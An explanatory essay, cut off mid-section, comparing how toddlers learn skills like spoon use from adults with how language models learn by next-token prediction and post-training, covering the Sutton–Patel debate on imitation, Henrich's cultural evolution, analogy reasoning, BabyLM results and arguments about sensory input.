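# How children learn from other people and how language models learn from text: the differences, and what they imply

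## Two ways of learning from other people

Children learn language, and most everyday skills, in the company of people who already have them. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, also learn language from people, but they start with text that people have already written. In the first and largest stage of training, called pretraining, a model learns to predict existing text one small piece at a time. Some researchers defend this kind of training by arguing that humans, too, get most of their knowledge by copying other humans. Others deny that children copy in any such way. Judging between these views requires some detail about what each learner receives, most of which can be shown with the example of a spoon.

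### A child and a spoon

Children tend to start feeding themselves with a spoon, clumsily, in their second year. In *Social interaction in the emergence of toddler's mealtime spoon use*, Nonaka and Stoffregen (2020) filmed twelve toddlers at lunch in a Japanese day-care centre over ten months. The toddlers first used a spoon independently at just under eighteen months on average. *Emergent tool use in infancy*, a study of children at home at 12, 18 and 24 months, found some tool use at the two younger ages but most at 24 months. So a two-year-old girl eating dinner with her father probably has some months of practice behind her and plenty still to learn. Films of slightly younger children give a fair idea of what the meal gives her to learn from.

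- She sees hands, mostly. The day-care toddlers looked at the caregiver's hand, or at what it held, for 19% of the time and at the caregiver's face for 3%. The odds of a look at the hand were about eight times higher while that hand was moving food or dishes.
- She hears talk meant for her. The caregivers spoke to the toddlers for roughly a quarter of the time. Fyshe (2025), in *Language Learning in LLMs and Babies*, describes speech to infants as simpler and shorter than speech to adults, more clearly pronounced, and often about toys, food or whatever is in view. The girl will therefore often hear "spoon" with a spoon in front of her.
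- She tries many things, and few of them work. Nonaka and Goldfield (2018), in *Mother-Infant Interaction in the Emergence of a Tool-Using Skill at Mealtime*, followed two boys at home, Kota and Daiji, who first got hold of a spoon at seven and eight months and first fed themselves with a utensil at about sixteen and fifteen months. In between they chewed spoons, banged them, threw them and smeared food with them. The researchers cut the films into fifteen-second windows: Kota aimed a utensil at food in 130 of them and fed himself unaided in 4, and Daiji's figures were 157 and 3.
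- She gets back a mouthful, or rice in her lap, and a reaction from her father. When Kota took a forkful of seaweed to two other dishes before it finally reached his mouth, his mother told him "You are very good."

The day-care toddlers seem to have looked for that reaction. Within two seconds of eating from the spoon or playing with it, they were more likely than chance to look at the caregiver's face. Nonaka and Stoffregen interpret this as checking whether the adult approved.

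It is less clear how much children learn from the spoon alone. Claxton, McCarty and Keen found that toddlers grip a tool better when they use it on themselves, like a spoon, than when they use it on something else, like a hammer. The gap remained when the experimenters made the consequences of a bad grip equally obvious for both kinds of tool, so more obvious consequences don't seem to fully explain it.

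The adult's role in the meal changes as the child's does. The two mothers rarely took hold of the boy or the utensil to guide a movement (in about 6% of the windows). More often they steadied a dish or slid it closer. Early on they kept food out of reach and put up with the banging; later they moved dishes into range as the boys began to aim at them. This is what psychologists call contingency, where the timing and content of a partner's actions depend on what the learner has just done. At one meal, Kota's mother said "open your mouth" as soon as he had loaded his spoon. When she left for the kitchen a little later, he repeatedly loaded it and carried the food from one dish to another. This is one anecdote about one boy, and both studies were observational, so neither can show that a child without such a partner would fail to learn.

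### A model and a sentence about a spoon

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by assigning a probability to each possible continuation. Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or parts of words.

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "She picked up the spoon". In pretraining, the model is trained to predict each word from the words before it, so it has to predict "picked" from "She", "up" from "She picked", and so on through "spoon". Nobody has to label anything, because the text already contains the correct answers.

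The table below treats the last of these problems as if only four tokens existed. The model gives each one a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The scores come from a four-word illustration by Jurafsky and Martin; the words and the two right-hand columns are new.

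| Token after "She picked up the" | Score | Probability | Change to score | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phone | 1.2 | 0.44 | −0.44 | 0.30 |
| book | 0.9 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 0.25 |
| **spoon** (the token that came) | 0.1 | 0.15 | +0.85 | 0.37 |
| of | −0.5 | 0.08 | −0.08 | 0.08 |

The loss, the number that training tries to make small, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came:

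loss = −log p(spoon | She picked up the) = −log 0.15 ≈ 1.9

With natural logarithms, the loss would have been about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The loss is zero when the model gives the right token a probability of 1. Real vocabularies have many more than four tokens. The larger models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, so a model that spread its probability evenly would have a loss of about 12.4 per token.

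Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine the scores) in the direction that lowers the loss. Applied directly to the scores, it would raise the score of the token that came next in proportion to one minus its probability, and lower every other score in proportion to its own probability. The table shows one such step of size 1, which lowers the loss from 1.9 to 1.0. An actual training step changes the scores only indirectly, through the weights. It is also usually far smaller and averages over a great many tokens, so no single sentence changes a model this much.

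In the table, "phone" loses more probability than "of", although "phone" is a good ending and "of" is nonsense. The loss depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and doesn't measure whether the other tokens would have made sense. "Phone" regains probability when the model trains on other sentences in which somebody did pick up the phone.

Although the model favoured "phone", it predicts the next word from "She picked up the spoon", because during pretraining the context always comes from the true text. Jurafsky and Martin call this practice by its usual name, teacher forcing, and compare training to a guessing game named after the mathematician Claude Shannon. One player picks a passage and the other guesses it word by word. After each wrong guess, the first player reveals the right word, and the guesser writes it down and carries on from there, so the guesser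 never has to continue from a mistake.

Language models learn a good deal from this procedure over an enormous number of sentences. For example, having learned that roses, dahlias and peonies are all flowers helps a model predict the last word of a sentence that lists them and ends in "flowers". But models learn words in a different order from children. Babies first learn nouns from their own lives, such as "mommy", while Fyshe reports that the early words of language models include "on", "you" and "his". A loss averaged over every token should produce something like this order, because the most common words count most in the average.

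None of this shows how a trained model works inside. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that prediction describes the process that shaped the model, much as reproduction describes the process that shaped humans, who don't think about reproduction when they do arithmetic. The essay adds that the brain may also learn largely by predicting its next sensation, a theory known as predictive coding. This is one theory of the brain among others, and the essay calls the analogy close but not exact. If the theory is right, the girl and the model both learn largely by prediction, and the differences between them must lie in what each predicts and what each can do about it.

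### Terms for learning from others

Social learning is learning that depends on observing or interacting with another individual, or with something that individual has made. The girl's dinner is an example, and so is pretraining on text that people wrote. Few skills are learned entirely from other people. Fagard, Rat-Fischer and colleagues (2016) note in *What Does It Take for an Infant to Learn How to Use a Tool* that infants rely on their own exploration and often benefit from watching others as well.

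Imitation is copying another individual's actions. Emulation is reproducing the result of those actions by whatever means the learner finds. If the girl copies her father's grip and the turn of his wrist, she imitates him. If she copies only the result, getting rice into her mouth with her fist around the handle, she emulates him. With text the distinction blurs, because the words on the page are both the writer's actions and their result.

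Cumulative culture is knowledge and skill that builds up over generations beyond what one person could work out alone. In *Richard Sutton*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's example of Arctic seal hunting, in which making the bait, finding the animal and preparing the meat safely involve too many steps for a newcomer to reason out.

In machine learning, behaviour cloning means training a system to output what a demonstrator did in each recorded situation, without letting the system act during training. Pretraining fits this description if the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. A known weakness of behaviour cloning is that small errors can build up once the system acts on its own. Reinforcement learning means learning by acting, receiving a reward and making rewarded actions more likely. The girl's attempts with the spoon look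 a lot like this, with rice as the reward. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders and the guest in Patel's interview, holds that people and animals learn this way and that language models are on the wrong track. Patel disagrees.

### What happens after pretraining

The language models that people use as assistants have been through both pretraining and post-training, which covers everything after pretraining, including learning from human ratings and from tasks whose answers a program can check.

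Jurafsky and Martin describe two stages of post-training. In instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, the model trains with the same next-token loss on instructions paired with good responses, so this is still behaviour cloning. In preference alignment, each example is a context with two possible continuations, one accepted and one rejected, usually by a person, and training makes the accepted kind more likely. Recent recipes have more stages. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) lists pretraining, mid-training, an extension to longer contexts, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, and *Olmo 3* (2025) has the same sequence.

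The largest model in *K2-Horizon*, for example, was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, and this stage took most of the computing power. About 10 trillion tokens of the pretraining material were machine-generated, so pretraining is no longer quite a matter of reading only what people wrote. Mid-training continued the same prediction task on about 1.9 trillion tokens that were chosen more carefully and already included records of software agents at work.

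The team then trained separate copies of the model by reinforcement learning in five areas, including search, tool use and scientific reasoning. Each copy acted in an environment such as a search engine, a closed-off computer or a simulated user. A checking program scored the outcome, and training reinforced whatever had succeeded. The team merged the copies into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations. Imitation therefore came last, the reverse of the order in the Instella-MoE recipe.

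The unit of feedback also changes. Pretraining scores each predicted token against the actual next token in the text. Reinforcement learning scores a whole response, which *Lecture 1* of the RLHF Book's course on post-training calls richer feedback. During pretraining, a model never learns from the consequences of its own output. Current assistants have also learned this way, through reinforcement learning, although most of their training is still prediction.

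### Where the two cases part

Five differences stand out between how the girl learns at dinner and how the model learns from its sentence. For each, we can ask whether the difference is real, whether people learn less well without the feature the model lacks, and whether a model learns better when its developers supply it.

- Senses and the amount of input. The girl sees, touches, tastes and hears, and by the standards of pretraining she hears very few words.
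- The route from observation to act. She watches a hand from the outside and has to find movements of her own that do the same job, while the model's examples come in the same tokens that it will have to produce.
- Finished work against process. Her father scoops in front of her, so she gets process information, meaning information about the steps by which a result was reached. A written text often gives only the result.
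- A responsive partner. Her father adjusts to her. A static record, meaning text, sound or video fixed before the learner meets it, cannot.
- Correction, meaning any signal, from a person or from the world, about how good the learner's own attempt was. She gets it with nearly every spoonful. In pretraining the model gets only a comparison between its prediction and the token that came, and feedback on what it does with its own words has to wait for post-training.

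## The argument from human culture to language models

Whether these five differences matter depends on what the comparison between children and models is meant to prove. Patel used the comparison to defend pretraining when he interviewed Sutton in September 2025. Sutton rejected it almost entirely, but the two agreed about more of the human evidence than either seems to have expected.

### What Sutton and Patel disagreed about

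Children, Patel suggested, begin by imitating. They watch people, try to shape their mouths the way their mother does, and say words before they understand them. Later they copy the hunting skills of their band, and only then do they learn mainly from experience. Sutton said that he saw nothing of the kind. He pointed to the first six months, when infants wave their hands and move their eyes around. An infant may want to make a sound it has heard, but nobody gives it an example of the movements that would produce the sound. (Researchers dispute whether newborns imitate at all.)

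Sutton also argued more generally that psychologists have identified basic animal learning processes for prediction and for trial and error, but none for imitation. He said supervised learning, or training on examples of the correct output, doesn't happen in nature. When Patel brought up school, Sutton answered that formal schooling is an exception and a bad basis for a theory, since squirrels learn all about the world without it.

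Patel argued that a newcomer to a skill like Arctic seal hunting, Henrich's example, has to begin by watching the elders and can make adjustments only afterwards. Sutton said he thought about this the same way, but he called imitation "a small thing" on top of trial-and-error learning and prediction learning. He said it may distinguish people from many other animals, but people were animals before they had language.

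Part of the remaining disagreement is about what needs explaining. Patel wants to know what allows humans to make semiconductors and go to the moon. Sutton thinks understanding a squirrel would get us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Sutton's claim also depends on what he means by "small". If he means that imitation accounts for a small share of everything a person learns, he may well be right. Kota and Daiji spent months banging and throwing spoons before they could eat with one, and nobody can copy a sense of balance from someone else. If he means that people would lose little without imitation, Henrich's examples count heavily against him. Several appear in Patel's *Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, an interview with Henrich from earlier that year. European explorers stranded in places where foragers had lived for thousands of years regularly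 starved, although they could walk, plan and reason as well as anyone. One party in Australia had camels, which escaped and did fine, and central Australia now has many feral camels. Camels can smell water from a mile away, and their digestive system detoxifies their food. Henrich argues that humans have lost many such abilities because they rely on cultural practices instead. If he is right, an animal such as a squirrel is a poor guide to how much people need to learn from each other.

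In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview* (October 2025), Patel conceded that human imitation "is not like supervised learning for AI", because people don't predict the next token in order to learn from their elders. He added that people don't collect a single well-defined reward either, so no machine learning method describes human learning exactly. He suggested that supervised learning might be to human cultural learning what planes are to birds.

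This comparison helps his case less than it might seem to. Planes fly without feathers, so a model might well acquire human culture by a route that no child uses. But before anyone had built a plane, birds showed only that something heavier than air could fly, not that any particular machine would.

### The argument step by step

Neither man set out the argument in full. It seems to run like this:

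1. Humans owe the abilities that set them apart from other animals mostly to culture accumulated over generations.
2. Culture passes from one generation to the next by copying.
3. Pretraining is copying.
4. So pretraining can do for machines what copying does for humans.

With his "small thing" remark, Sutton disputes the first premise, or at least its importance. But the premise has good support. According to *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages*, a review article, a whole population of people with fairly weak individual intelligence can, over generations, produce tools and practices far more sophisticated than any single genius could invent. Even paper clips and dinner forks went through a series of worse versions first.

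Derex and Boyd (2015), in *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, tested part of this with a computer-based experiment in which people and software bots made virtual artefacts. Groups made more complex artefacts than any isolated individual could in the same time. They did best when information from others was easy to get and when the population was large and only partially connected. Because the experiment compares groups and individuals over equal time, it can't show that a lone inventor would never reach the same complexity. The starving explorers are probably better evidence for that.

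The best example supporting the second premise is bitter cassava, or manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Rinsing it improves the taste, but the remaining cyanide builds up in the body. Populations in South America developed a long procedure that makes it safe. A cook who relied on her own judgement would probably stop too early, because the harmful amounts are too small to taste. When cassava reached Africa without the procedure, people processed it badly and developed goitre.

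In Henrich's explanation, such procedures can spread without anyone understanding them. People tend to copy healthier and more successful families in many ways, including their recipes. Something similar seems to hold for bows. Henrich describes research by Jacob Harris, Kim Hill and Rob Boyd, who asked the Hadza, foragers in Tanzania, how their bows worked. The Hadza had learned some of the mechanics from using them, but they didn't know why the compression of the wood matters, and they couldn't say much about other materials because they had never tried any.

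So people do copy, sometimes without knowing why, and do better for it. It is less clear that copying is the whole process:

- Tinkering. *Children and innovation*, a paper on play in cultural evolution, quotes the anthropologist Balikci's observation that learning among the Netsilik, an Inuit people, went on entirely through observation and imitation, without any formal teaching. This looks like just what Patel needs, and from the Arctic too. But the paper goes on to treat this as active learning, in a setting full of toys and places to experiment. It calls the main process guided variation, in which learners take up what others do and then modify it through their own attempts.
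- Teaching. *Costly teaching contributes to the acquisition of spear hunting skill* concerns adolescents among the BaYaka, who are foragers. Its title gives the main finding. Its introduction cites theoretical work which predicts that teaching will evolve where observation and imitation don't easily pass on a complex and useful skill.
- Reasoning. Derex and Boyd found that the participants' ability to reason played an important part in producing innovations.
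- Practice. Henrich told Patel that men in foraging societies reach their physical peak in their early twenties, but that the best hunters are between 36 and 40. At 18, young hunters don't yet bring home enough to feed themselves. Some of those extra years may go into watching better hunters, but a good part of them must go into hunting.

The second premise therefore holds only if "copying" includes a lot of trying, being taught and working things out. Pretraining is copying in a much narrower sense, because the model learns to output the token that a writer chose.

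Both men attack the third premise here. Sutton insists that language models mimic people, but he objects that a child never receives an example of the action it should take, whereas a model receives one for every token. Patel concedes much the same point more mildly in his remark about supervised learning, although he also tries to narrow the gap by describing next-token prediction as reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. If "copying" means one thing for people and another for machines, the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises. That leaves an argument from analogy, that pretraining resembles human cultural learning in some respects and so may have some of the same results.

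Henrich doesn't make this argument. When Patel asked him about future AI systems as cultural learners, he said he had no strong opinions. He saw great potential for them to enlarge what he calls the collective brain, meaning all the people who can exchange ideas. But he worried about systems that copy too faithfully, because a huge number of human innovations began as copying mistakes. He also worried about systems too uniform to receive the shocks, such as wars and pandemics, that bring new information into human societies.

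### Three conclusions of rising strength

Somebody who defends language models by pointing to human culture could mean any of three things.

- The transmission claim: copying can pass on what no single learner would rediscover.
- The first-stage claim: copying static text is a sound first stage for a system that then learns by acting.
- The sufficiency claim: copying static text is enough.

No one in this dispute really opposes the transmission claim. Sutton accepted it for seal hunters, and he accepts something close to it for machines in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), written with David Silver, who had a central role in Google DeepMind's game-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero. Silver and Sutton write that imitating humans is enough to reproduce many human capabilities to a competent level, and they list poetry, physics problems and medical diagnosis among the things a single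 language model can attempt. The claim hardly needs the analogy with children, since anyone can check what a trained model can do.

Silver and Sutton object that copying also passes on mistakes. They suggest that an agent trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might explain a physical problem in terms of spirits, while one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago would use Newtonian mechanics. People got beyond each of these ways of thinking by making hypotheses, running experiments and updating their principles, and Silver and Sutton argue that an agent will have to do the same.

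Patel defends the first-stage claim, which Sutton denies. Patel's main argument is that reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce, and an untrained model won't have any. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, a model choosing at random would produce one particular ten-token answer about once in 10^54 attempts. After pretraining, the model gets some answers right, and reinforcement learning can build on those. Patel says that this is how models came to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that nobody could have trained them to do it from scratch.

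Besides arguing that text offers no ground truth against which to check a belief, Sutton makes two replies in the Patel interview. First, a learner in the world isn't limited to rare rewards, because it can also learn from everything it senses after each action. The second reply draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, his 2019 essay, which argued that methods able to exploit growing computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. Patel asked why one couldn't start with human knowledge and then switch. Sutton answered that this never has to be bad, but in practice it always has been, and he speculated that researchers become psychologically attached to the human-knowledge approach. This objection is about researchers' habits and gives no reason to think that pretraining itself damages a system's ability to learn later.

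The game-playing programs don't settle the matter. AlphaGo learned first from human games of Go, and AlphaZero learned without them. Both played better than any human, and AlphaZero was the stronger. Sutton takes this to show that human knowledge was a handicap, while Patel takes it to show that human knowledge didn't prevent superhuman play, even if it didn't help much at that scale. Go also has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it unusually easy to learn from scratch. Silver and Sutton themselves write that reinforcement learning agents of that period never moved beyond simulations to open-ended problems, and that human data supplied the breadth they lacked.

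AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems, is one of the main examples in Silver and Sutton's essay, and it fits the first-stage claim rather well. It began with a static record of about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then learned by acting, generating about a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. Silver and Sutton use it to show how much experience can add.

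Both sides have compared human data to fossil fuel. Patel borrows the comparison from Ilya Sutskever, formerly chief scientist of OpenAI, and applies it to pretraining data. Patel argues that the fuel will run out, but that nobody could have gone straight from the water wheels of 1800 to solar panels. In a *Wired* interview excerpted in Folha de Pernambuco's *Quem é David Silver, cientista por trás de nova aposta bilionária*, Silver said human data gave the field an incredible shortcut, and he compared systems that learn for themselves to renewable energy. Both think human data is limited and was useful, but they disagree about whether the next system needs it.

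Silver is now betting that it doesn't. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, is trying to build a learner that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, from motor skills upwards, with no pretraining. This description comes from *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin of Sequoia, a venture firm that backs the company, so it is a friendly one. In September 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reported a valuation of $5 billion, which reflects investors' hopes, and the same plan of reaching superintelligence by the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems. The first-stage claim would be in serious doubt if such a system became as broadly capable as a pretrained one, and more so if it did so at a similar cost.

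It is hard to find anyone who holds the sufficiency claim, that learning from text is enough. Sutton comes close to attributing it to supporters of language models when he describes their dream as teaching an agent everything in advance, so that it never has to learn during its life. Patel told him that these supporters also expect the vast majority of future computing power to go into learning from experience. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* reports that some researchers at DeepMind, and many at Anthropic and OpenAI, still think language models can go a long way. But current language models also go through reinforcement learning, so these researchers can believe this without believing that text is enough.

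Whether text is enough depends largely on the ability in question. Silver and Sutton grant that imitation can reach competence in many areas, but think it unlikely to reach superhuman ability on its own. Human culture suggests the same, since there would have been no long cassava procedure to copy if every generation had only copied the one before. An objection to language models that shows only that static text is insufficient therefore doesn't count against the position Patel defends.

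### When a difference weakens an analogy

Children and language models differ in almost every way one could list, but counting differences is a bad way to judge the argument from human culture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by the philosopher Paul Bartha, explains that some differences have nothing to do with the conclusion, and neither do some similarities. For example, "has the same colour as" among swans has the same formal properties as "is congruent with" among line segments, but nobody would conclude that congruent lines are likely to turn up in groups because swans of the same colour do. The philosopher David Hume, by contrast, held that any departure from similarity between two cases weakens the evidence in proportion, and by that standard the argument would be weak.

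Mary Hesse proposed a stricter test in the 1960s: an analogy fails if the new case turns out to lack an essential property or causal relation of the familiar one. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by analogy with the flow of fluids, but later discovered that heat, unlike fluid, is not conserved. Hesse therefore considered the analogy unacceptable.

Bartha finds Hesse's test too strict, because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. For example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter. This makes it reasonable to guess that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area, even though boxes differ from rectangles in many important ways.

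Bartha's own account has two conditions. The familiar case must contain a clear connection between the known similarities and the further feature that the argument carries over. There must also be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, which means that no feature critical to the connection is known to be missing there. Here the familiar case is human learning, and the connection runs from copying other people to acquiring abilities that no individual would work out alone. A difference between children and models therefore weakens the argument only if it removes something that this connection depends on. That is why each of the five differences has to face the same three questions:

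1. Is the difference real? Children must have the feature and models must lack it. Some differences that hold for pretraining disappear in post-training, so the answer can depend on which stage of training somebody has in mind.
2. Does human learning suffer without the feature? If people who lack it learn about as well from others, the human connection between copying and ability doesn't depend on it, and neither does the analogy.
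3. Does a model gain when given it? A feature can be critical for people and still be unnecessary for machines, because a machine may get the same benefit in another way. If developers supply the feature and the model improves, it probably had no full substitute.

Patel's bird analogy shows why the question about models is needed. Birds have feathers and planes don't, and a plucked bird can't fly, but adding feathers to a plane wouldn't help it. Someone who stopped after the first two questions would have concluded that planes can't fly.

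A difference that passes all three tests harms some of the three conclusions more than others. Bartha lists among the common guidelines for analogies that a weaker conclusion makes an argument more plausible. The transmission claim is weak enough to remain plausible despite most differences. The sufficiency claim fails if models need even one thing that static text can't supply. The first-stage claim depends on the order of training. It stands if developers can add the missing feature after pretraining and get the full benefit, but fails if a model that starts without the feature never catches up with one that had it from the beginning.

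The evidence for these tests is uneven. Developers can train two models that differ in one feature and compare them, although finding no difference may mean only that they supplied the feature badly. Researchers can't deprive a child of conversation to see what happens, so the evidence about people has to come from children whose circumstances deprived them of something, adults who learned a skill in an unusual way, and laboratory tasks that may last only a few minutes.

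## Senses, body and the amount of input

By their second birthday, children have heard between 2 million and 25 million words. The largest K2-Horizon model processed 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining alone. A common explanation for this gap is that children need fewer words because they can see, touch and taste what the words are about. If that is right, models given sight and touch should need much less text.

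### How many words a child hears

Researchers estimate how many words a child encounters by extrapolating from samples. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023) used a million words a month as a rough upper limit on the speech around a child, and about 100,000 a month for children who grow up with little talk. He added roughly ten million words a year for a young person who reads two or three books a week.

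The table compares his totals with the training corpora of two models. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022, trained on about a trillion tokens. K2-Horizon's corpus is one of the larger ones whose size a developer has disclosed.

| Learner | Words heard or read | Chinchilla's tokens, as a multiple | K2-Horizon's tokens, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little talk | 6 million | 170,000 | 2.5 million |
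| Five-year-old, much talk | 60 million | 17,000 | 250,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, little talk, no reading | 30 million | 33,000 | 500,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, much talk, heavy reader | 400 million | 2,500 | 38,000 |

The table follows Frank in treating a token as a word, which exaggerates the gap by about a third. Frank put the gap at three to five orders of magnitude, and K2-Horizon's corpus widens it by a little more than one order of magnitude. Leaving out the roughly ten trillion machine-written tokens would cut the figures in the last column to about a third of their size.

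Other estimates are similar. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, that is about 1.1 trillion words. Fyshe gives a smaller ratio, a thousand to one for a 13-year-old, but this implies that the teenager has encountered a billion words, several times Frank's upper bound.

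Frank offers three explanations for how children manage with so little input, and they can all be true. Evolution may have given infants built-in knowledge of objects and agents, or constraints on how their brains learn. Children's senses connect words to things. Much of the language children hear comes from people who are talking with them. He adds that some of the gap between children and models may come from the tests, because researchers give children simple tasks with plenty of help and give models hard ones.

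A language model starts from random weights, while a baby is born with whatever evolution contributed, so a comparison that begins at birth leaves that contribution out. Evolution could explain the gap in how much input they need, even if the senses explain none of it.

### Training on a child's share of words

BabyLM, a competition that began in 2023, tests how well language models learn without the extra words. Entrants train a model on at most 100 million words, or at most 10 million in a smaller track. At a million words a month, a child would need a little over eight years to hear 100 million.

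*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the current rules. Entrants may use any text within the limit. The organisers supply a corpus of about 28 million words of transcribed talk with children, 26 million from children's stories, 22 million from film subtitles, 15 million from the simplified English Wikipedia and 8 million from adult conversation. A model may go through its text about ten times, and may also learn from pictures or from exchanges with a larger model.

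The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical point, as in "the spoons are clean" and "the spoons is clean". The model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual human raters score close to 90%.

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) collected the best results in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*. GPT-BERT, the 2024 winner, reached 81% after 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. It learns partly by filling in blanks using the words before and after them, whereas a listener never has the later words in advance. The best model that only predicts the next token, as in ordinary pretraining, reached 75% after 100 million words.

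These are good scores for so little text. But BLiMP may be a poor measure of what the other trillions of words are for. In the 2025 round, according to Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, some entries scored about as well on it as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The small models fell short elsewhere:

- Tests of understanding, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The small models stayed well below both people and the Llama model.
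- Conversational sense. Another team tested whether models notice when a speaker breaks the unspoken rules of conversation, for example by saying too little or something irrelevant. Models trained on 100 million words fell well short of children.
- Learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt, known as in-context learning. The organisers wanted to test for it and gave up, because models of this size can't do it reliably. They cite work that found the internal machinery for it only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, more than six times what Frank's heaviest reader has met by the age of twenty.

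The last of these matters most, because even a child who has heard very little talk can learn the rules of a new board game at school. So grammar doesn't seem to need trillions of words, but the flexibility that people find impressive in large models seems to, at least with current methods.

The 2026 round isn't over, and there is no overall report yet because the workshop is in late October. *Qwenfant* (Edman and Fraser, 2026) describes the entry that led the new multilingual track, which covers English, Dutch and Chinese, when they submitted it. The entry beats their baseline by 11 points, partly because a large language model summarised and translated its training text. This weakens the comparison with a child, because that model was presumably trained on far more language than any child hears. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the track's best grammar score in any of the three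 languages on the early May leaderboard was 80.75%, on English BLiMP. The official tests for the text tracks, listed in *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026), also check whether models learn words in the order that children do.

Some researchers have drawn a large conclusion from small models. Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little to work out the grammar of their language without inborn constraints specific to language, an argument known as the poverty of the stimulus. Language models have no such constraints, so a model that learned grammar from a child's input would count against him. Bazin and colleagues argue that BabyLM doesn't show this:

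- On constructions that figure in Chomsky's argument, the models do much worse. A next-token model trained on 10 million words scored 65%, and such models hardly beat chance on forming questions, even with more text. Children reach adult-like grammar by about five, on roughly 50 million words.
- Children hear each sentence once. The organisers have defended repeated passes on the grounds that people can go back over their memories, and Bazin and colleagues reply that nobody has justified this.
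- Nobody agrees on what a realistic corpus is. One of the 2025 winners trained on no speech to children at all.
- Making the text more childlike hardly matters. Models trained on 4.3 million words of talk with children scored the same on BLiMP as models trained on that much Wikipedia. Entrants have also tried arranging the text from easy to hard, a method called curriculum learning in The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, without consistent gains.

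They add that none of this proves Chomsky right. Their last point seems the most useful for comparing children with models. If models gain nothing from the simple, well-timed speech that adults use with children, then either that speech matters less to children than many psychologists believe, or children get something from it that a transcript leaves out, such as who was speaking and what everybody was looking at.

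### Counting what comes in through the eyes

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks that counting words misses most of what a child takes in. His sum, which he has given in talks and online posts, covers the first four years. By then a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the two optic nerves carry about two megabytes a second to the brain:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2,000,000 bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10^14 bytes

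K2-Horizon's 15.1 trillion tokens, at about four bytes each, come to 6 × 10^13 bytes. By this count, the four-year-old has received twice as much data as the model. The 48 million words the child has heard, at six bytes each, come to 3 × 10^8 bytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of the visual input.

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the writer Gwern Branwen calls the raw bitrate of vision meaningless, because most of what the eyes deliver is repetitive and predictable. Somebody looking at a screen receives two megabytes a second and learns almost nothing from most of it. Branwen notes that attempts to measure the information in a picture usually find it equivalent to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens.

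His figure allows a rough recount. If a child sees the equivalent of one really new picture every ten seconds, and each picture is worth a thousand tokens, 16,000 hours makes about six billion tokens, some 2,600 times fewer than K2-Horizon's. One new picture a second would make 58 billion, still far fewer than the model's. The ten-second figure is a guess, and the result depends heavily on such assumptions, which can put the child ahead of the model or three orders of magnitude behind it.

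LeCun has answered that a system needs redundancy to learn by predicting its input, since no system can learn to predict noise. He is right that some repetition is necessary, and a child needs it to learn that cups fall. But the thousandth falling cup teaches the child much less than the tenth, so the calculation is still wrong to count them equally.

Branwen also doubts that artificial networks are bad learners when the data are the same. His examples include an experiment in which Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023) raised newborn chicks in chambers where the only object was a virtual one, and trained vision models on simulated first-person footage from the same chambers. The models learned to recognise the object from new angles, as the chicks did. This was one narrow task and didn't involve language, but it suggests that eyes alone don't give an animal a great advantage over a network with the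 same view.

Branwen also argues that if bandwidth made children intelligent, blind people should be much less intelligent, but their reasoning ability is often normal. Someone blind from birth misses nearly all of LeCun's 10^14 bytes. Hearing can't replace them, since each auditory nerve has about 30,000 fibres and each optic nerve about a million, although touch presumably supplies a good deal more.

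### Learning without sight or without movement

The best-known evidence that seeing isn't enough comes from Held and Hein's *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior* (1963), which studied ten pairs of kittens, most of them raised in the dark until they could walk steadily. Each pair then spent three hours a day in a striped cylinder. One kitten, in a harness, walked around a central post, while a system of bars and chains carried the other in a small gondola, copying the walker's movements. Both kittens saw much the same stripes go past, but only the walker produced that motion with its own steps.

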